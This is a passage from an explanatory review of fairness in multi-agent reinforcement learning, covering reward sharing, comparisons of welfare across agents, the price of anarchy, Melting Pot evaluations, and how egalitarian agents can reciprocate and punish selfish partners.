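The scheme minimises sharing but doesn't ensure a fair result. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one agent earns three times as much as the other, mutual cooperation might yield 9 and 3. Each agent can keep half of its reward. The richer agent needs to give its partner only 1/18 of its reward to make cooperation worthwhile, which leaves 8/18 unassigned. It can't keep this remainder, because defecting would then be worthwhile again. If it gives the remainder to its partner, both end up with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could instead distribute the remainder among agents that cooperated,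 using a fairness rule the agents had agreed on.

The calculation requires a complete payoff table, whose size more than doubles with each additional agent. A game with 17 agents took 86 seconds to solve on a laptop, but the table for 30 agents would contain about 30 billion numbers.

Agents can also learn whom to share with. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and occasionally tries a small random change in how it divides that reward. If its return falls during the trial, it adjusts its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone. The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, which compares the total cost in the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost.

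In one test, four selfish drivers all took a new shortcut, and their journey time rose from 65 minutes to 80. With D3C, the average time stayed close to the best possible. In five-agent Cleanup, team reward always produced two cleaners and three eaters, while D3C agents took turns and all had positive returns. However, D3C doesn't guarantee the highest total reward, and Willis and colleagues note that it fell short of fully cooperative agents in the experiments with reinforcement learners.

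*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) extended D3C to goals other than total reward. In the same traffic network, average journey time was lower when drivers' reward shares were adjusted to reduce both journey time and inequality than when they were adjusted to reduce journey time alone. But sharing rewards can't produce every outcome. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each player chooses a degree of cooperation from 0 to 1, no division of the rewards makes one player cooperate more than halfway and the other less than halfway.

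### Why agents can share too much

Sharing improves an agent's incentives but makes the agent's own contribution harder to detect, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose the rewards of seven agents fluctuate independently and by similar amounts. At s = 0.29, the variation from an agent's own reward is about as large as the combined variation from the other six. With a full team reward, the agent's own variation is only about 40% as large as that of the others combined, so it needs more experience to learn which of its actions were useful.

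One result can be a lazy agent, a term that Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017. Once one agent has learned to do something useful, a second agent may get in its way by trying new actions and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do little. This is a failure of learning, since the second agent would help the team if it could find a better policy. Sunehag and colleagues addressed it by learning to split the team's expected return into a part for each agent. Their method requires training the agents together, which is difficult when they belong to different companies.

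Sharing only part of the reward is another way to keep an agent's own contribution visible. In the separate test by Willis and colleagues, agents at the estimated self-interest level earned higher total rewards than agents with a full team reward in both Harvest and Cleanup. The main experiment supports this only weakly, because total rewards just below the estimated level were not significantly lower. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) studied agents that weigh their own reward, their team's and the whole group's. In two settings where the agents' interests were not fully aligned, equality was high and average reward was significantly higher than under full alignment.

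Sharing too much reward can lead to bad outcomes even for agents that learn perfectly. The cost-sharing games in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) provide a simple example. Two agents can each use an old server that costs 4 or a new one that costs 1, and they split the cost if they choose the same server.

| Servers in use | First agent pays | Second agent pays | Total cost |
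| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents use the old one | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first agent moves to the new one | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both agents use the new one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both agents start on the old server, a selfish agent moves to save 1, and the other then follows. Agents with a team reward stay, because the first move would raise the total cost from 4 to 5. If each agent puts weight s on its own cost and 1 − s on its partner's, the first agent moves only if s > 2(1 − s), or s > 2/3, because moving saves it 1 and adds 2 to its partner's cost. Agents that share more than a third of their costs can therefore remain on the old server, where the total cost is four times the minimum.

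Congestion games, where a route becomes slower as more agents use it, have a similar problem. Let α be the weight an agent gives to each other agent's cost, compared with 1 for its own. When delays rise linearly with the number of users, the total cost in the worst equilibrium can be as high as

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

times the lowest possible total. This is 2.5 for selfish agents and 3 for agents with a team reward. Chen and colleagues give a three-agent example that reaches the limit. With a team reward, the agents can stay on routes with a total cost of 27, although other routes would cost only 9. One agent could reduce its own cost from 9 to 8 by switching, but it would raise another's cost by 1, so it has no reason to go first. A selfish agent would switch, and the others would then follow.

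These are worst cases. In the same class of games, the best equilibrium has a total cost of at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, so this bound falls from 2 to 1 as agents care more about one another. If each agent chooses one link from a common set and doesn't randomise, even the worst equilibrium improves with altruism. The danger is greatest when several agents have to change their choices together, and a way to coordinate that change would help them more than sharing more reward.

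## How can agents tell who is worst off when their rewards are not comparable?

Reward sharing is simplest when agents exchange something all their principals value equally, such as money, but many rewards aren't like that. One designer might give a delivery agent 1 point per parcel, and another might give a heating agent 100 points for each degree it warms a room. Both agents would learn their tasks, but if one ended the day with 60 points and the other with 500, nobody could tell from these numbers which principal was worse off.

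### How a change of scale changes the answer

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 10 also multiplies the value of every policy by 10, so the agent's best policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an observer can't learn the scale of an agent's rewards from its preferences between gambles, or even from unlimited data on its optimal behaviour. Noisy choices can reveal the scale if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. But the observer must also know how error-prone each person is to tell a careless person from someone with little at stake.

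An objective that compares agents depends on the scale of their rewards. The table shows which outcome each objective favours after various changes to the payoffs in the original Chicken game.

| Change to the payoffs | Maximin | Team reward | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Multiply the column player's by 10 | Only the row player defects | Only the column player defects | Both cooperate |
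| Add 10 to the column player's | Only the row player defects | Both cooperate | Only the row player defects |
| Cube everyone's | Both cooperate | Only one player defects | Both cooperate |

Multiplying the column player's payoffs by 10 leaves both players' best replies unchanged. Mutual cooperation now yields (3, 30), and the outcome where only the row player defects yields (4, 10). The row player has the lower number in both, so the second outcome ranks higher under maximin, even though the row player exploits its partner. Under team reward, the best outcome is (1, 40), where only the column player defects, because the column player's large payoffs dominate the sum.

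Adding 10 to each of the column player's payoffs raises every total by 10, so outcomes keep the same ranking by team reward, but the row player looks worse off. Cubing all the payoffs turns (3, 3) into (27, 27) and (4, 1) into (64, 1), which changes which outcome has the highest total but not which has the highest minimum.

Nash welfare is unaffected when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant, though not when a constant is added. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) applies this property to the price of anarchy. Rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if it is defined using total utility, but not if it is defined using Nash welfare.

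### What each objective has to compare

The economist Amartya Sen developed a general way to analyse this problem, which Roberts (2006) reviews in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The first step is to decide which comparisons between people are meaningful. An acceptable objective must then give the same ranking after any change of scale that preserves those comparisons.

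d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used this approach to derive both the utilitarian sum and leximin. In both cases they assume that a ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those outcomes, that a gain for one person at nobody's expense is an improvement, and that it doesn't matter which person is which. If an observer can compare only gains and losses between people, the sum is the only ranking that meets these conditions. If the observer can compare only levels of welfare, the result is leximin, given two further conditions. People whom a choice doesn't affect must have no influence on it, and the ranking must not simply favour the best-off. If no comparisons between people are possible, one person's preferences have to decide everything.

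The objectives in the earlier sections therefore need different information.

| Objective | What an observer must be able to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Maximin and leximin | Who is worse off |
| Team reward | How much each agent gains or loses |
| Inequity aversion and generalised Gini welfare | Both of these |
| Nash welfare | Neither, but each agent's gains need a benchmark outcome |

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a grid operator must limit how much solar power households feed into the grid. If a lost unit of power costs every household the same, the operator can minimise the total loss. If it can tell only which household is hit hardest, it can use maximin. If the cost per unit differs between households and the operator can't check it, the operator can still use Nash welfare, with a complete shutdown as the benchmark.

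Sen (1976) thought people were much more likely to agree on who has the higher welfare than on a numerical scale for comparing it. That is a practical advantage for maximin. Most people would agree that a household with an empty car battery is worse off than one with a full battery, even if they couldn't say by how much. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that the advantage was real because they thought an observer who can compare welfare levels could usually compare gains too.

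Some objectives need more than comparable levels and gains. Roberts shows that if an objective treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, it must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10), because a change of unit and zero point can turn one comparison into another. An objective that becomes stricter as inequality grows therefore needs a fixed reference level, such as the income a person needs to live on. A guaranteed minimum, which most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted, needs one too.

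A common unit has to come from outside the agents' preferences. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a test for finding one. If an extra dollar always adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever else they have, a dollar can be the unit. Several units may pass the test, and choosing between them requires further economic or moral reasons. For people who maximise expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, Nash welfare and a sum of utilities scaled to the same range each correspond to a different choice of unit. A common unit makes gains comparable, but it doesn't set each person's zero point, so it doesn't show who is worst off.

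### Scaling rewards by each agent's own range

*Fairness over Equality* proposes judging each agent by its position between its own worst and best results. It introduces the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | After scaling |
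| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the first defects | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Only the second defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

With the original payoffs, the second prisoner is behind in every outcome, so an aversion to being ahead never affects its choice, but an aversion to being behind makes defecting more attractive. If the first prisoner cooperates, defecting saves the second prisoner a year and narrows the gap from five years to two, a total gain of 1 + 3α. If β is above one third, the first prisoner, who is always ahead, prefers to cooperate whatever the second does. If both have these preferences, only the second prisoner defects.

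Scaling subtracts an agent's worst payoff from each of its payoffs, then divides by the difference between its best and worst. In this example, scaling removes the extra five years. If β is above one third, each prisoner now prefers to cooperate when the other does, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

For games with many steps, the method makes three changes to inequity aversion and to social value orientation:

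- It scales each agent's running trace of rewards by the lowest and highest values that trace has reached.
- It multiplies each agent's social penalty by a weight that the designer chooses, so that agents with more influence on the environment face a stricter standard.
- It lets agents see the traces only of agents in view. They rely on estimates for the rest, which they update with more recent information from the agents they can see.

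The researchers tested the method in Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 per apple and half 1.5. A hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps. They also tested it in Coins, a two-agent game in which either agent can pick up any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose points. One agent earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5.

Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents in Harvest received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents then ate the remaining apples. Since standing still does not close the gap, the penalty probably obscured the reward for eating.

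Social value orientation with a target of equal rewards caused a different problem. Both types of agent fired the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. This suggests that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since removing them brings the rewards closer together.

With all three changes, this difference disappeared and both types cooperated more. In Coins, both inequity-averse agents learned to collect only their own coins. The method also helped when agents earned the same per item but had different abilities, such as being able to fire a wider beam.

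These comparisons test the three changes together, so they don't show how much scaling contributed. The weights may explain much of the result. The researchers set them by hand, and in Coins they made the high-reward agent's inequity penalties three times as heavy as the low-reward agent's. When different companies trained the agents, a designer may not know which ones have the advantage.

### Need, entitlement and the range

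Scaling is the right remedy when rewards differ only because of an arbitrary design choice. If a designer multiplies one Chicken player's payoffs by 10, scaling undoes the change and maximin favours mutual cooperation again. But scaling also removes differences that matter. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per apple because its principal benefits less from each apple. If every agent has eaten the same number, that principal is worse off, yet the scaled rewards are equal.

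Scaling looks fair in the prison example because a previous conviction seems a good reason for a longer sentence. If the second prisoner faced the same extra hardship because of an illness, many people would see it as a reason for leniency. The payoffs would be identical in both cases, so the agents couldn't tell from the payoffs which view to take.

Scaling by range assumes that everyone is entitled to the same fraction of their own potential. If Ann's agent can earn up to 100 and Ben's up to 10, returns of 50 and 5 count as equal, and a loss of 10 for Ann matters as much as a loss of 1 for Ben. Philosophers discuss a similar zero-one rule, which assigns 1 to the top of everyone's preference scale and 0 to the bottom. Daniel Hausman argued that this rule was the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that it was unfair. Weintraub disputes that it is the only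 way in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

Scaling an agent's trace by the range it has experienced, instead of the range it could achieve, can also make an agent that has always done badly look fully satisfied. Suppose two agents' traces have both been as low as 0. One has never been above 2 and is now 2, while the other has been as high as 20 and is now 10. Their scaled values are 1 and 0.5, so the second agent counts as worse off. *Fairness over Equality* reports that the ranges settled quickly in training, but a stable range may still be far below what an agent could have earned with better opportunities.

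An option that nobody chooses can also affect the result. In an example from Hall and colleagues, one option costs two agents 2 and 4, another costs them 4 and 2, and a third costs each of them 3. Dividing each agent's costs by their range, which is 2, and adding them up gives the first two options the same total, 3. If the third option's costs change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. The first option's total is then 4/3 and the second's is 5/3, so the first wins, even though the costs of these two options haven't changed.

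### Judging others by one's own rewards

In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent sees what the others observe and do during training, but sees only its own reward. It learns to predict that reward from its own experience, then applies the same model to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

In five-agent Cleanup, estimating the other agents' rewards and prospects worked about as well as seeing their true rewards. The most productive group saw the true rewards and ate 1,530 apples per episode, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. The inequity-averse group that shared work and apples almost equally used estimates. It produced about 12% less, but its Nash welfare was 270, compared with 70 for the most productive group.

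Hiding the true rewards was not enough to produce this equality. When agents used the same estimates but gained from others' success, some groups still split into cleaners and eaters. In Harvest, the estimates were less useful because the 50-point fine dominated what the model learned. The most productive group with access to true rewards gathered 657 apples, about 560 of them taken by one agent, while the best group without access gathered 416.

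In Cleanup with a 15 × 15 window, the inequity-averse group gathered no apples when it estimated what others would earn next, and 111 without that estimate. Its reward estimates, which still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, did not cause the collapse. Adding the estimate of future earnings to agents that saw the true rewards also reduced their return to zero, although another inequity-averse group with true rewards and no such estimate gathered 573 apples. Knowing exactly what others have earned is therefore not enough if an agent misjudges what they will earn next.

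Another version held up better. It does not change each agent's reward, but uses the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. With the small window, agents that gained from others' success gathered about 1,280 apples, roughly as many as with a full view. With a memory of earlier observations, they gathered 1,725.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran a test in which two of the five Cleanup agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own rewards can't detect this difference. Even so, the poorest agent earned 224 in the inequity-averse group that used estimates, compared with 117 in the group that saw true rewards. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they earned about twice as much. This also happened when agents could see the true rewards, so the test doesn't show whether judging others by one's own values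 would mislead agents that do respond to such differences.

Suppose Ann's agent values an apple at 2 and a berry at 1, while Ben's agent values an apple at 1 and a berry at 2. Ann's agent has seven berries and Ben's has five apples.

| Whose values | Ann's agent | Ben's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's agent | 7 | 10 |
| Ben's agent | 14 | 5 |

Suppose each of two agents concludes that it is worse off than the other. If both are averse to being behind, each has a reason to fine the other, although swapping what they have would make both better off. If they have maximin objectives, each will try to raise its own return. The agents disagree about who is worse off even though each one's objective is well defined.

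### What agents need to know

For maximin, the agents need a shared measure that ranks their principals' welfare correctly, but it doesn't have to capture welfare exactly. Hall and colleagues show that a proxy is good enough if it is linked to welfare by the same increasing function for everyone. Waiting time meets this condition if longer waits are always worse and people who wait equally long are equally badly off, whether or not the twentieth minute is worse than the first. For team reward, each extra minute must also harm everyone by the same amount, however long they have already waited.

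Someone also has to decide what to measure. In Harvest, it could be apples eaten, the benefit each principal gets from them, or the fraction of an agent's best possible return. These measures can identify different agents as worst off, and reward data cannot settle which measure is fair. The agents also need to agree on what period to compare returns over and whether to count expected future rewards.

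Agents can sometimes tell who is worst off even when they know only roughly how their rewards compare. Roberts describes Sen's proposal to rank outcomes only when every plausible scale gives the same ranking. To use Sen's example, few people would doubt that the Romans together lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained. To apply this approach to agents, suppose that zero means the same for Ann and Ben, and that one of Ben's points is worth between half and twice as much as one of Ann's. If Ann's agent has 10 points and Ben's has 30, Ben's points are worth between 15 and 60 of Ann's, so Ann is worse off on any plausible scale. If Ben's agent has 12 points, they are worth between 6 and 24 of Ann's, and the agents can't tell who is worse off. They could give priority to the worst-off agent in clear cases and otherwise use a rule agreed in advance, such as taking turns.

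## Do egalitarian agents hold up against selfish partners?

Even agents that can tell who is worst off may face a selfish partner. The simplest such partner always defects. The table shows an agent's best reply to it under each objective, then the agent's payoff and the partner's.

| Agent's objective | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | Defect: 1, 1 | Cooperate: 1, 4 |
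| Team reward | Cooperate: 0, 5 | Cooperate: 1, 4 |
| Maximin | Defect: 1, 1 | Cooperate: 1, 4 |
| Nash welfare | Defect: 1, 1 | Cooperate: 1, 4 |
| Inequity aversion, α below 1/3 | Defect: 1, 1 | Cooperate: 1, 4 |
| Inequity aversion, α above 1/3 | Defect: 1, 1 | Defect: 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the team-reward agent does worse than a selfish one. It cooperates with a defector because that gives a total of 5 instead of 2, although the partner gets all 5. The maximin agent replies exactly as a selfish agent would in both games. An agent that cooperates with a defector is the worse-off player, so raising the lowest payoff means raising its own.

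In Chicken, though, the maximin agent cooperates with any partner, so a selfish partner can exploit it by defecting without risking a crash. Defecting against a selfish agent does carry that risk, because a selfish agent yields only if it expects its partner to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a maximin agent's best reply is to copy its partner, so a selfish partner that moves first should cooperate, as it should with an inequity-averse agent.

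When α is above one third, an agent refuses to yield, which leaves its principal 1 point worse off if the partner never gives way. But a partner that knows about the agent's aversion and can still change its move has no reason to defect.

How easily selfish partners can exploit an agent therefore depends on the game as well as the agent's objective. Cleanup resembles Chicken because an agent that stops cleaning may end up with no apples. A maximin agent would probably keep cleaning while selfish partners ate. In Harvest, where the motive for defecting is fear, it would be more likely to join the others in stripping the trees.

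### Guilt in a mixed group

Hughes and colleagues call an aversion to being ahead "guilt", and they concede that their "guilty agents are quite exploitable". They base this on Cleanup, where guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group shared it.

A simplified model in their paper helps explain why. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, which is less. If a fraction f of a large group cooperates, the average payoff is d − f(d − c), so a defector is f(d − c) ahead of the average. With a penalty of β per point of lead, cooperating is better when

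βf(d − c) > d − c, or f > 1/β.

If β is 2, at least half the group must already be cooperating before guilt outweighs the gain from defecting. With running traces, the total penalty can be this large even when β is small. Replacing guilty agents with selfish ones lowers f. At first the selfish agents profit from the others' cooperation, but once f falls below the threshold, the guilty agents have reason to defect too.

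### Melting Pot

Most experiments test agents with the partners they trained with, which is weak evidence of how they would treat strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) addresses this with a suite of 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in a game without limit, but only with one another. In the test, they play alongside a background population of bots they have never met, and they can't learn any further. The score is the tested agents' average return, excluding the bots' returns.

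The researchers trained three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version whose objective was the group's average return. This table shows some results for V-MPO, which had the best average score.

| Game | Group | Selfish | Prosocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 trained together | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | 6, with 2 defecting bots | 7.0 | 6.2 |
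| Chicken | 8 trained together | 12.5 | 22.3 |
| | 5, with 3 defecting bots | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Clean Up | 7 trained together | 0 | 188.6 |
| | 4, with 3 free-riding bots | 0 | 28.4 |
| Commons Harvest | 16 trained together | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | 14, with 2 over-harvesting bots | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| | 10, with 6 over-harvesting bots | 15.9 | 13.4 |

A minority of uncooperative bots eliminated most of the prosocial agents' advantage in every game, but whether prosocial agents then did better or worse than selfish ones varied. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two defectors in a group of eight, prosocial agents did worse under all three algorithms. In Chicken, prosocial and selfish agents did about equally well across the algorithms, as one would expect if selfish agents also do best by yielding to a committed defector. In Commons Harvest, prosocial agents did better than selfish ones with two over-harvesters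 in a group of sixteen, but worse with six.

Clean Up is the clearest case in favour of prosocial training. All three prosocial versions learned to keep the river clean, and no selfish version did. Even when three free-riders exploited them, prosocial agents earned something, whereas selfish agents in their place earned nothing. However, the prosocial agents depended on a division of labour. When copies of a single V-MPO agent filled all seven places, the average return was only 13.5.

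Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones across the suite, but being exploited explains only part of the gap. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single agent joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate. Selfish agents earned 21 to 31, and prosocial agents earned about 6. Leibo and colleagues treat exploiting the bots as correct, so an agent scores lower if it cooperates with them.

Other low scores come from the training rather than the objective. In the Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 among themselves, but a single one placed among seven bots that mostly foraged earned 2.4, hardly more than an agent acting at random. A selfish OPRE agent in the same position earned 26.4. Hunting alone lowers the total return, so an agent that maximised team reward would have foraged too. The researchers suggest that prosocial agents learned only to cooperate because they had never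 met anyone who didn't.

Melting Pot's prosocial agents all had a team reward, so its results can't show how maximin agents would do against selfish partners. The payoff tables suggest that maximin agents would do better than team-reward agents against defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma and no better in Chicken.

### What a high score measures

A later contest used the suite to compare entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios they hadn't seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the best entries won by cooperating well. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how likely each entry is to have each ability, and how well it does when a scenario doesn't require that ability.

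The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios that did not require abilities such as reciprocity and following conventions. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at these. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games, and Tešić and colleagues suggest that some learning-based entries may also have specialised in particular games.

The estimates for individual abilities are rough, because few scenarios required some of them and several labels overlapped. The model also kept only the seven requirements that were associated with lower scores, so it may have missed abilities that the best entries had. Still, a high average on Melting Pot is weak evidence that an agent can cooperate without being exploited. A more direct test would separately report what an agent earns with cooperators, what it loses to defectors, and what its partners earn.

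### Populations with mixed preferences

Training agents with a wider range of partners might prevent the failure in the Stag Hunt. McKee and colleagues gave agents target reward ratios and compared populations that shared one target with populations whose targets varied. In uniformly altruistic populations, a few agents collected most of the reward, and McKee and colleagues describe the others as supporting those few however much the group changes, which a free-rider could exploit.

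Mixed populations shared rewards more widely than uniform ones. The median return in Harvest was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. Equality in Cleanup was 0.87 in mixed populations with an average target of 75°, compared with 0.41 among uniform altruists.

It isn't clear that diversity caused the improvement. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, which may work better than 45° or 90° even without mixing, and no uniform population had a 75° target for comparison. At 45°, the only average the two kinds of population share, mixing raised the total return only from 666 to 764 in Harvest and from 1 to 6 in Cleanup.

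These results also do not show that altruists can cope with selfish partners. Targets varied little within each population, so a population with an average target of 75° had hardly any agents with targets below 45°. Even within this narrow range, agents with more altruistic targets tended to end up with less relative to the rest of their group.

### Making cooperation conditional

A more direct safeguard is to keep the egalitarian aim but cooperate only with partners that also cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

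In a game like Harvest, no single move counts as defecting. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) therefore measure defection by how much the partner gains from it. Their agent first learns two policies by playing against itself, a cooperative one that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish one. During the game, it estimates how much the partner gains from each action compared with what the cooperative policy would have done. It adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then the agent cooperates again.

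In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects once gains 2. Each round of mutual defection gives it 2 less than mutual cooperation would, so one round of punishment only cancels the gain, and it takes a second to make defecting a loss. In Chicken, a partner that defects once gains 1. If the agent then defects and the partner yields, the partner gets 1 instead of 3, so one round of punishment is enough.

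Future rounds also have to matter enough to the partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best by cooperating if continued cooperation is worth sufficiently more to it than continued punishment. With the two payoff tables, their condition requires the chance of another round to be above 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and above 1/3 in Chicken.

The method also requires the agent to know the partner's rewards well enough to estimate its gains, and there must be a punishment that leaves the partner worse off. In Chicken, selfish training might teach the agent to yield instead of punish. The agents must agree on what cooperation is, because if there are several good joint plans, an agent may punish a partner for following a different one. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that a designer can replace the sum of rewards with another cooperative objective, and maximin is an obvious candidate.

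For a maximin agent in Chicken, however, punishing a defector lowers the minimum in that round from 1 to 0, so it makes sense only if the agent considers returns over the whole game. If the agent yields for ten rounds, it gets 10 and its partner gets 40. If it instead yields once, crashes once, and thereby persuades the partner to cooperate for the other eight rounds, they get 25 and 28, which raises the minimum from 10 to 25. If the partner never changes, each crash lowers the agent's return by a point with no later gain.

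### Aiming for an equal outcome and punishing deviations

Repeated-game methods can build the egalitarian aim into the strategy. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) describes FolkEgal, a two-player algorithm that first computes what each player can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. It then looks for the joint plan that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over this guarantee. If a player departs from the plan, the other punishes it by holding it to its guarantee.

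Both players can guarantee themselves a payoff of 1 in each of the two payoff tables. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 more than that, so it is FolkEgal's target in both. In the modified Chicken game, a lone defector gets 6. Taking turns to defect then gives each player 3.5 on average, which is 2.5 more than the guaranteed payoff, so FolkEgal would aim for that instead. Neither player could gain by breaking the turn-taking, even for a single round.

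FolkEgal requires both players' payoffs as input. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) covers players that must learn the payoffs as they play. Against an arbitrary opponent, part of its algorithm limits how far the player's total payoff falls below what it could guarantee itself. This shortfall is at most on the order of √T over T rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The bound doesn't ensure an equal share, and the proof applies only to games that repeat the same payoff table, not to games whose state changes.

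Comparing rewards between players remains a problem. The *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the egalitarian target can move when one player's rewards change scale. Two agents that use different scales could each treat the other's fair plan as a deviation and punish it.

Even without such disagreements, an agent may punish too much, because rewards are often uncertain and a harmless action can look like a defection. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) therefore describes an agent that punishes only deviations that substantially lower its own payoff, and stops once the partner has lost more than it gained. This leniency can prevent cycles of needless retaliation, but it also lets a partner get away with small violations.

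### Learning to reciprocate

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) changed the training so that agents would learn to reciprocate, instead of programming a rule for punishment. In each training episode, agents share random fractions of their rewards with one another. Each agent sees only a noisy estimate of who shares with whom, and some agents know more than others. An agent that isn't sure whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's behaviour.

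In the test, the agents play the ordinary game without sharing. Baker used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average during training. Selfishly trained agents learned to always defect. Agents trained with random sharing cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. With three agents, they also learned, though not reliably, to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others.

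Reciprocity emerged only when agents had unequal information about their relationships and played against earlier versions of one another in training. It never emerged when teammates always shared almost equally and everyone knew the teams. This fits the Melting Pot results, where prosocial agents also shared fully and had no reason to watch for defectors.

Baker's agents are selfish when they play the ordinary game, so prosocial rewards serve only to teach them reciprocity. They cooperate because they have learned that cooperating increases their own reward, and they may give no weight to the welfare of a partner too weak to retaliate.

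### Newer methods and remaining gaps

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative agent, with and without a safeguard, against a selfish partner that learned with PPO. The cooperative agent sees only its own rewards. It predicts how its partner will respond to each action, estimates what it would earn in the partner's place, and adds that estimate to its own expected return.

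In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, the agent without a safeguard earned 0.7 per round and its partner 3.7. The safeguarded agent switched for a fixed period to a policy that tries to lower the partner's return whenever the partner's actions had reduced its own return too much. The pair's total then rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish agents. The safeguard worked even when both agents were still learning. Unlike a fixed defector, however, the partner could learn from being punished.

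Switching was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup. The total return was 14 for two selfish agents, 18 when the unconditional cooperator replaced one of them, and 16 when the switching agent did. These differences are within the variation between runs. The switching agent made its selfish partner clean somewhat more, but it fired at its partner far more often. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is coordination.

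Language-model agents can also reciprocate. In a test from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and lower quantities were more cooperative. When the researchers made one agent choose 5.625, the other retaliated with 5. When they then made it choose 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. Cooperation faded near the end of the game because fewer rounds remained in which to benefit from it.

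*Kant-Q* (2026) trains agents to reach an outcome where each makes the choice it would want everyone to make, which gives them equal rewards in symmetric games. This produces cooperation even in one-shot games, where there are no later rounds, but it lacks the protection that retaliation provides against agents that deviate.

Larger groups are also harder because an agent that stops cleaning to punish one free-rider hurts everyone else too. Retaliation can also spread, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario from Melting Pot where each of seven bots cooperates until partners have defected on it twice, and then defects against everyone. A selfish A3C agent that joined them earned 52.3, compared with 8.7 for its prosocial version. When the bots retaliated after a single defection, the selfish agent's return fell to 32.9, but the prosocial agent still earned only 9.1. The bots' retaliation reduced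 the gain from defecting but did not remove it, and much of the punishment fell on other bots that had been cooperating.

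## Can participants gain by looking needy or doing less?

Reciprocating agents can punish a partner's defection only if they can detect it. When a rule divides resources or rewards equally, a selfish participant can visibly follow the rule but still exploit it by misstating its needs or working less. A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, needs or abilities.

### Claiming to need more

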